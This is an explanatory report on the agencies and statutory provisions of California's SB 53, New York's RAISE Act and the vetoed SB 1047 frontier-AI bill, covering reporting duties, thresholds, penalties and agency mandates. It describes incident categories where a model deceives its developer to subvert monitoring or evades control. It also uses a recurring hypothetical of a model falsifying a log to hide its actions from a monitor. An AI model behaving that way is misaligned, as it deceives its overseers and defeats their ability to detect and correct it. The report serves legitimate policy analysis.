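# State agencies that administer California's and New York's frontier AI safety laws

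## What the laws require and what a receiving agency does

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the developers of these models to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report certain incidents and risk assessments to a state agency. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency, receives these reports. New York created an office to receive them within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers.

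The two laws share most of their wording by design. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version that adopted much of the California text and kept several of New York's own provisions. They made the change through a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that makes the changes New York's governor and legislature agreed to when the governor signed the bill.

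SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. It sets no state standard for how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, presents this arrangement as an answer to a dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Reports to the state are supposed to supply some of that evidence.

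### Which developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so a company can have duties under the law before it finishes a model.

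Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory in a rich corporate group would therefore count as large. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

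The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the chapter amendment to the RAISE Act, adopted both thresholds. It also limited the act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempted academic research by the state's accredited colleges. SB 53 has no such clauses, so it may apply to developers based outside California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that set the state's thresholds, though only the Legislature can change them.

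### What developers publish and what they send

Developers must publish two of the required documents. The first is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased models and how it responds to incidents. The developer writes its own framework and must then comply with it. The second is a transparency report, which accompanies each new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers must report basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

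The documents that go to the state are mostly confidential. Both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They also exempt assessments of the risk from internal use, which is the developer's own use of a model and may begin well before any customer sees it.

| Document | Who owes it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The developer's website, with a review at least once a year |
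| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The developer's website, by the time of deployment |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | The state agency, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | The state agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
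| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Large frontier developers, in New York only | The state agency, at least every two years |

Developers may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The public may also send incident reports to either agency. California protects certain employees who take concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. Morrison Foerster found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

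### Catastrophic risk

Much of what developers must assess or report depends on the term "catastrophic risk". Both laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident of a certain size. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. It must also come about in one of these ways:

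- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the threshold applies to a "single incident," losses from unrelated incidents are not added together. A hundred unrelated frauds worth $20 million each total $2 billion, but none comes close to the threshold.

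The definition excludes several risks even when the possible harm is large enough. It leaves out risks from information a model outputs if the public could find it in much the same form without using any foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

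### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A critical safety incident is an event that triggers a developer's duty to report, unlike a risk, which the developer assesses in advance. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same four kinds of incident in the same words.

One kind of incident concerns model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that a thief would need to run a copy. It occurs only when someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) the weights without authorization and death or bodily injury results, so a theft that injures nobody does not count.

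Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk also qualifies. No one has to be killed or injured, because property damage above $1 billion can be enough. Neither statute defines "materialization", but the natural reading is that a disaster as large as the definition of catastrophic risk describes must have happened.

Developers must report a loss of control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. The statutes do not define loss of control, so developers have to decide what the phrase covers.

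The remaining kind is deception by the model, which requires no harm. The model has to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, so a model that lies to testers who set out to provoke lying does not trigger a report. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that technical judgment first, since it decides whether to file.

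Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered more incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late changes that addressed opponents' concerns included limiting certain incident categories to events that actually result in harm. The whistleblower chapter still uses broader wording, under which an incident involving model weights can also consist of property loss without injury. That wording helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not expand what a developer must report.

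CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the reporting threshold as high, met only by deaths, injuries or a materialized catastrophic risk. This is nearly right, but it omits deception, which can also meet the threshold.

### From receipt to penalty

Suppose a developer reports to the state that, during ordinary internal work, one of its models falsified a log to hide its actions from a monitoring program. The state has to complete several separate tasks before that report leads to any consequence.

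The agency first needs a working channel for receiving reports and a secure place to store them. A report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

In this example, someone reading the report would then need to judge whether the falsified log shows a real increase in catastrophic risk or a minor fault, and whether the danger continues. If there were many reports, the reader would also have to decide which to take up first. Ziosi counts this triage among the design choices California makes in implementing the law.

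A few sentences will rarely settle such questions, so the agency's next task is to ask for more, such as the original logs, the developer's own investigation, and perhaps access to the model. Any agency can request this material, but the developer can simply decline unless the agency has the legal power to demand it.

If the answers are alarming, someone may need to order the developer to make a change, such as repairing its monitoring, restricting the model or shutting it down. This is the task that could prevent further harm, and it requires the most confidence in the technical judgment behind it.

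The last task is to penalize violations. Under both laws, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A developer that had a serious incident but reported it on time and had followed its framework would owe nothing under these clauses. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but are not mentioned in the penalty clauses.

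A law can give these tasks to different bodies, or to none. In both states the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can sue for the penalties just described. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, an agency separate from the attorney general receives the reports, though the DFS office can also impose its own daily penalty for failures to register. Bodies that split the tasks this way have to share information, and both laws allow the receiving agency to pass incident reports to other parts of government.

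California's legislature wrote in its findings, the statement of reasons at the head of the statute, that incident reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's finding is otherwise similar but mentions only monitoring. Such findings grant no powers, and the operative sections of each law determine what its agency can do.

### Mandate, expertise and budget

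Three tests make it possible to compare the agencies.

An agency's mandate is what it may legally do, and the main evidence for it is the wording of the statute. For example, both agencies "shall" review incident reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so they must review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's is optional. The mandate test also covers which of the tasks above the law assigns to the agency and which it leaves to someone else.

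Expertise is the ability of an agency's staff to judge a technical report. For the falsified log, the agency would need people who know how developers monitor their models and can tell a thorough explanation from a thin one. Evidence of expertise includes job descriptions, appointments and arrangements with outside specialists. General experience in emergencies or financial regulation may be useful but not enough.

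Budget here means the money and staff positions assigned to this work. The parent department's total budget is a poor guide, since nearly all of it may go to other duties. The legislature may also have authorized money for positions that are not yet filled.

The tests are separate because a body can pass one and fail another. An agency that has the power to shut down a model but no staff who can understand the report might use that power badly or never use it. Skilled staff without a mandate might see a danger and have to rely on the developer to act voluntarily.

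### Laws and bodies by date

- **September 2024:** California's Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a broader frontier AI bill whose versions proposed a Frontier Model Division and a Board of Frontier Models.
- **June 2025:** A working group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report, the basis for SB 53.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom approves SB 53, which makes Cal OES the receiving agency. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.
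- **19 December 2025:** Hochul approves the original RAISE Act on condition that the legislature pass the agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs S. 8828, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records, and the amended RAISE Act now provides for the DFS office.
- **18 September 2026:** Newsom directs Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees the state's administrative departments, to recommend stronger AI safety laws.
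- **17 November 2026:** New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announces a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) also reports that the DFS office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has opened registration.
- **18 November 2026:** Newsom releases California's recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Two recently signed state laws accompany them: SB 813, on independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors.
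- **1 January 2027:** The RAISE Act takes effect, and Cal OES begins its annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed.

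## SB 1047's Frontier Model Division and Board of Frontier Models

Before California assigned the handling of frontier AI reports to an existing emergency agency, its legislators tried to create a specialist regulator. Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Over the next seven months, legislators moved the proposed regulator from one part of state government to another, added a board to supervise it, and then removed the regulator but kept the board. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

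SB 1047 would have required more of developers than SB 53 does. It applied to "covered models", which in most versions meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 has no such prohibition. A regulator enforcing SB 1047 would therefore have had to judge whether a model's risks were unreasonable, which is harder than checking whether a company had filed the required documents.

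### A division in the Department of Technology

As introduced, California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology, which manages the state government's computer systems. Developers would certify each year that they had complied with the law. The division would review the certifications and publish a summary of its findings.

By the spring the division had a long list of other duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, listed these among them:

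- advise the attorney general on possible violations
- issue guidance, standards and best practices for preventing unreasonable risks
- accredit private bodies to certify that developers followed those standards
- publish incident reports with identifying details removed
- run confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law
- draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a covered model had injured
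- advise the Legislature on AI bills when asked
- appoint advisory committees, including one to tell the governor when an AI event might justify a state of emergency

Issuing guidance was the division's strongest power because the bill required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included any guidance the division issued. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell which industry practices or standards bodies would also count. It wanted the state to wait until the federal U.S. AI Safety Institute had finished its own standards. Wiener answered that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt and that California had to act. The committee supported the bill's aim but conceded that the wording was "arguably overly vague".

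Some supporters thought the division was too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that developers would assess their own compliance. It asked Wiener to let the division audit them or to require audits by private firms that the division had certified. The Senate Judiciary Committee was sympathetic, writing that overseeing such complex technology might depend on independent audits and on "building up the resources" of the division. Later versions of the bill addressed audits more fully than the division's resources.

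### The move to GovOps and the five-member board

The California Legislature's 5 June version of SB 1047 still placed the division in the Department of Technology. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), proposed moving the division to GovOps, the agency that contains the Department of Technology, and having a new Board of Frontier Models direct it. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates the resulting text to 20 June.

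The committee wanted a board because it was also giving the division two new powers. From 2027, the division would issue annual regulations updating the computing power threshold for covered models. It would also accredit auditors, and from 2028 no developer could use or release a covered model without a certificate from one of them.

The committee thought the bill needed a way to change both of its computing power thresholds. The leading models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations set in the bill. Smaller models might turn out to be dangerous, or models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless and create more paperwork than the division could handle. The committee had even less confidence in the threshold for fine-tuning, the additional training of an existing model. A company could fine-tune another developer's model with nearly a third of the computing power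 originally used to train it before the bill treated the result as a new model and the company as the responsible developer. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that these powers would let the division determine which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce compliance. It hoped that a board with several perspectives would keep the work "fair and free of bias". The remark about enforcement went further than the bill, which left lawsuits to the attorney general. But the bill did give the division control over the computing threshold, an unusual power for a small division. The committee limited that power by letting only the Legislature change the $100 million cost requirement.

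The board would have five members. The governor would appoint a member of the open-source community (developers who release models for anyone to use and modify), a member of the AI industry and an academic, each subject to confirmation by the state Senate. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one member of any background. None of the seats required knowledge of AI safety, weapons or cybersecurity. The governor could also appoint an executive officer to run the board, subject to Senate confirmation, and dismiss that officer at will.

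The same committee amendments that gave the division a say over which developers the bill covered also weakened its guidance. Developers no longer had to implement the guidance and only had to "consider" it.

The 3 July version removed one of the division's new powers, the accreditation of auditors. Developers would still hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the division would only issue guidance on how to conduct a good audit.

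### What the division could have done

The most developed plan for the division is in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July, which listed twelve duties for it. Developers would have had to send the division their safety protocols and any changes within ten business days. They would also have had to submit annual certifications, signed by a senior officer under penalty of perjury, that described the critical harms a model might cause and, from 2028, included the latest audit report. Incident reports would have been due within 72 hours.

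SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. An event qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. A theft of weights could therefore require a report before anyone had used them or been hurt.

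In the earlier example, a model falsified a log to hide its actions from a monitoring program. If this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, the developer would have had three days to tell the division. The division could have compared the report with the developer's protocol, which it already held. It would have published an anonymized account, and it could have told the attorney general that the developer seemed to be breaking the law. It might also have issued new guidance on monitoring, which other developers would have had to consider.

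The bill gave the Frontier Model Division no general power to demand further records from a developer, inspect its premises, test its models, fine it or order a shutdown. Its only explicit right to request records applied to operators of large computing clusters, who had to keep information about customers with enough computing power to train a covered model. A judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but only in a lawsuit, and only if the model had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

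The division also could not have delayed a release, because developers had to submit their first certification within 30 days *after* making a model available. Accounts of the bill as a licensing system were therefore wrong, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said at the time. Supporters overstated the division's role too. The Senate Judiciary Committee had called it the central government body overseeing the development of frontier models in California, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, backed the bill because he wanted "legislation with real teeth". But enforcement power belonged to the attorney general and the courts. The division would have been closer to their technical adviser, with one regulatory power of its own.

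The division would also have described the kinds of AI event likely to amount to a state of emergency and the responses the governor could order, without restricting the governor's authority. AI specialists would thus have advised emergency officials, roughly the reverse of the arrangement under SB 53.

### Fees, the fund and the likely cost

Fees on developers were supposed to fund the board and the division. The February bill let the division charge the fees, and the California Legislature's July text set them at a level that would cover, but not exceed, the reasonable costs of both bodies. The money would go into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund. The division could spend it only after the Legislature had appropriated it, so the fees would not have made the division financially independent.

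This arrangement would have had few companies to charge in its early years, because the bill's fee was for submitting a certification and few companies would have submitted one. Wiener had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would reach a "very small handful" of developers. If five of them had shared an annual budget of $5 million, for example, each would have owed $1 million a year. In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee believed that no existing model came near the threshold, which meant there was nobody to charge at the time. The state would probably have had to pay the first staff with general tax money and recover the cost later.

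The bill set no staffing level or employee qualifications for the division and appropriated no money. According to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate Appropriations Committee voted seven to none on 6 May to place the bill on the suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs to the state, and then scheduled a hearing for 16 May. The vote shows that the committee expected a significant cost, but it does not separate the division's cost from that of CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster. The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave no dollar figure either.

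The state's *Fiscal impact estimate report* (2026) analyzed a later ballot measure that would have created a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It estimated that establishing and running the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by registration fees, annual assessments and penalties. The commission is only a rough comparison for the Frontier Model Division, which might have cost much less if it had mostly read reports and written guidance. Still, the estimate suggests that a specialist regulator with real capacity needs more than a few positions in an existing department.

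### The August 2024 amendments

SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024) reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 15 August. Wiener amended it at the same stage. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments moved the division's "three most important responsibilities" to GovOps: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

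| | February to early June | 20 June to July | August to passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division in GovOps | GovOps itself |
| Supervision | The department's director | Board of five | Board of nine, which approves rules and guidance |
| Incident reports go to | The division | The division | The attorney general |
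| Effect of state guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it |
| Money | Fees and a dedicated fund | Fees and a dedicated fund | Neither |

The change gave the state more power over auditors. The division could only have advised them, whereas GovOps would have issued binding rules to protect the independence and quality of their work. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties from auditors who broke those rules intentionally or recklessly. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also moved the start of audits from 2028 to 1 January 2026. GovOps had until 1 January 2027 to write its first rules, so audits could have run for a year without them.

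GovOps also had to update the computing thresholds for training and fine-tuning by the same date and every year after. If it missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force until it updated them. Its guidance and audit rules had to be consistent with those of the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This partly addressed the trade associations' complaint about conflicting standards.

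The division's other work either moved to the attorney general or ended. Developers would now send their incident reports and annual statements of compliance to the attorney general, who could also demand the full text of safety protocols and audit reports. The public would see redacted copies of the protocols and audit reports, whereas the July version had required developers to send their protocols to the division but not to publish them. The August version ended the division's duties to review compliance statements and publish findings, to publish anonymized incidents, and to give the attorney general technical advice. The attorney general's office, now the only recipient of the reports, would have needed to hire or borrow the expertise to read them, and the bill did not specify how.

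The fees and the dedicated fund were removed along with the division. Penalties would have gone to an existing fund for the attorney general's enforcement work. GovOps and the board would have depended on the ordinary state budget, and the bill set aside no money for them.

### The nine-member board

The enlarged board had clearer requirements for expertise. Calvin described the additions as specialists in weapons, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and AI safety, and the final text set out nine seats:

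| Seats | Required background | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
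| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | None stated | Senate Rules Committee |

The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, keeping the majority that the earlier version gave the governor with three of five seats. Members could have served for up to eight consecutive years. The California Legislature also added independence rules, which the five-member version lacked, barring members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, doing incompatible work, or holding a financial interest in an entity subject to the board's regulation. People who owned shares in a leading AI developer would have had to sell them to take the industry seat, which would have narrowed the field of candidates. The rule against instructions would have been harder to rely on because members served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a governor could have replaced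 an appointee over a disliked vote.

The board's main power was to approve GovOps' regulations and guidance before they took effect. It could block a new computing threshold, but the bill gave it no authority to write one. It did not receive incident reports, examine models or bring lawsuits. Calvin wrote that the board remained "to oversee the work" of GovOps under the bill. That description is fair, but the oversight was of another state agency, and neither body supervised AI developers day to day.

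The August version of SB 1047 put the most expertise in the board, which had the least contact with developers. Its nine members, most of them specialists, would have judged draft rules. The agency writing those drafts would not have been required to have AI staff, and the office receiving urgent reports would have had no formal right to the board's advice. They could still have cooperated, and the executive officer might have hired capable people, but the bill left that to appointments and budgets that the state never made.

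### Why the division was dropped

According to Calvin, the division was removed because stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead", meaning the cost and complication of a new bureaucracy. Wiener's office added that enforcement had always belonged to the attorney general, so abolishing the division would simplify the structure without much affecting the state's ability to hold bad actors accountable.

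That is correct about lawsuits, because the division never had the power to sue, but it is less convincing about the work that comes before a lawsuit. The attorney general would have lost an adviser who regularly read safety protocols and could compare one company's with another's. Some violations are obvious, such as a missing report. A technical adviser matters most for violations that depend on whether a developer's tests were adequate.

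In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered to support the bill if Wiener made several amendments, including eliminating the division. The company wanted the state to deter catastrophes by holding developers responsible for harm, and to avoid prescribing safety practices while the science was still immature. Under that approach, the state had little need for an agency whose main job was to write standards. Wiener accepted part of the argument. The same set of amendments, as Calvin explained, limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. But GovOps kept the duty to issue guidance, so the state still had some role in writing standards.

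Many of the public objections concerned the bill's requirements for developers more than the agency. The Chamber of Commerce coalition complained of vague duties and conflict with federal standards. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought the bill made developers guard against imaginary threats and would favor the largest companies. Wiener replied that the vast majority of AI startups would have no new duties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the companies likely to be covered had already promised the White House similar precautions. Removing the division addressed the complaint about bureaucracy but did not resolve the larger dispute over developers' duties.

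### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day. Newsom vetoed it a month later, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could adapt as the technology changed.

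Newsom did not cite the agency design as a reason for his veto. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models when he summarized the bill, but did not criticize its membership, cost or place in GovOps. The veto is therefore not good evidence that he opposed or supported a specialist AI regulator.

But his complaint about adaptability does bear on the agency's mandate, because GovOps could have updated only half of the test for which models the bill covered. It would have revised the computing threshold every year, which supporters could cite as the bill's mechanism for keeping up. A newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing power, and a fine-tuned one more than $10 million, and only the Legislature could change those amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. Calvin presented the fine-tuning limit as a protection for open-source developers precisely because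 no agency could alter it. If a cheap model had turned out to be dangerous, GovOps could not have brought it under the law by lowering the computing threshold.

Wiener left both the division and the board out of SB 53, his 2025 bill, and the Legislature assigned the incident reports to Cal OES. Some of SB 1047's ideas, including state oversight of private auditors, returned in California's 2026 plans.

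## What SB 53 lets the California Office of Emergency Services do

Drafts of SB 53 would have required developers to report serious incidents to the attorney general until September 2025, when legislators changed the recipient to Cal OES. The Assembly's analyses of the bill do not explain the change. Under the final law, Cal OES must review the reports and may pass them to other officials, but it has almost no power over the companies that send them.

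### From the attorney general to Cal OES

SB 53 drew on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom's working group published on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. According to passages the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July 2025, the group wanted developers to report adverse events and users to be able to report them voluntarily, because the combination would produce the most evidence. It noted that governments collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses in other fields. It argued that pooled reports would reduce the gap between what companies and governments know and help officials weigh the costs and benefits of later rules.

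The working group mainly described a system for learning from incidents, which is a different job from responding to emergencies. The July version of SB 53 gave both jobs to the attorney general. The committee doubted that the attorney general was "the appropriate authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat". Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring developers to report imminent dangers to law enforcement within 24 hours. The attorney general would still receive every incident report within 15 days.

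In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million in each later one. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, who would review reports, investigate and enforce the law. The department said it would need new funding to carry out the bill.

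Amendments dated 5 September then redirected the reports to Cal OES. The change came so late that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the floor vote still included Wiener's statement that developers would report to the attorney general. The analysis also repeated the Department of Justice's estimate, which assumed that the department would review the reports.

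Cost may have influenced the decision, but none of the analyses gives it as a reason. Speed is a less likely explanation. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the committee wrote that law enforcement was "better equipped to respond swiftly and effectively in ways OES may not", repeating its July comment about the attorney general with the agency's name changed. The same analysis does not include the move to Cal OES in its list of changes that Wiener made to address opponents' concerns.

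### What the bill lost on the way

The September amendments also removed several provisions that would have given the state more information or more control.

| Subject | July 2025 version, with the committee's amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Go to the attorney general | Go to Cal OES |
| A model crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Developer must report it | No report required |
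| Theft of model weights | Developer must report it even if nobody is hurt | Developer must report it only if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends summaries to Cal OES in confidence |
| Definition of a large developer | Attorney general may update it by regulation | Only the Legislature may change it |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
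| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated dangerous violations committed knowingly | $1 million per violation |

The auditors would have checked whether each large developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. They would have had access to any material they reasonably needed, and would have sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days of finishing.

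The committee argued strongly for these audits in July, comparing self-assessment to students grading their own exams. It also accepted that the auditing industry was immature, so the requirement would not have started until 2030. The working group also thought transparency was not enough without outside assessment, partly because developers do not fully understand their own models' risks. Without the audits, Cal OES depends on what developers and members of the public choose to report.

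The attorney general's power to update the definition was meant to keep the law current as training became more efficient and dangerous models needed less computing power. But if smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only propose a solution to the Legislature.

### Who reports, and what a report contains

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report their own critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Members of the public may report incidents too. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

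SB 53 gives some employees who want to warn the state a reason to go to the attorney general instead of Cal OES. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they take certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but it does not list Cal OES. An employee who used Cal OES's public reporting channel might still have protection under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force. But that law covers suspected legal violations, and a dangerous incident may not involve one.

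The July version required reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified and a short description. SB 53 adds a fourth item, whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. This may help Cal OES handle reports correctly, because the law requires stricter protection for "any reports related to internal use".

The four items do not include the name of the model, the cause of the incident, what the developer has done about it or the date the developer discovered it. A developer may include some of this in the description, but it could give all four items in a paragraph and leave most of it out. Cal OES can probably add questions to its form, since SB 53 appears to set a minimum, but the law does not expressly require developers to answer the added questions.

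### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If a model deceived its developer in January and the developer found out on 1 March, the report would be due by 16 March. SB 53 does not define discovery, so the developer might argue that it found only a suspicious log on 1 March and did not discover the deception until it confirmed it weeks later.

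The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days. The final law partly addresses this by letting a developer amend its report when it learns more. But amending is optional, so Cal OES could receive a preliminary account and never see the results of the developer's investigation.

The shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when a developer learns that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then warn an authority appropriate to the nature of the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction.

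Under this duty, the developer must decide which authority is appropriate, perhaps the local police for one incident and the FBI for another. Cal OES might qualify as a public safety agency in some cases, but the law does not name it here. SB 53 does not require the authority that receives the warning to forward it. As the committee explained in September, a developer that has alerted law enforcement still has 15 days to report to Cal OES, so the agency could learn of an emergency two weeks after the police.

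The 24-hour rule also does not cover some dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, because it applies only to critical safety incidents and most of those require actual harm. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer learns that they plan to use the model in an attack the following week. SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft within 24 hours or 15 days, because it has not yet injured anyone. Under the July version, the theft alone would have counted as a critical safety incident, and the imminent danger would have triggered the 24-hour duty. Other laws may require a warning, and a sensible company would probably give one anyway.

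### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The committee considered this important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released, and the public transparency reports cover only released models.

A developer can replace the default three-month schedule for sending summaries with another "reasonable" one by notifying Cal OES in writing. The law does not expressly let Cal OES reject the new schedule, and it does not specify what a summary must contain or how long it must be.

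The trade groups opposed even this confidential version. They called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that, without "ironclad safeguards", criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information. SB 53 does require Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and to protect the reports from unauthorized access.

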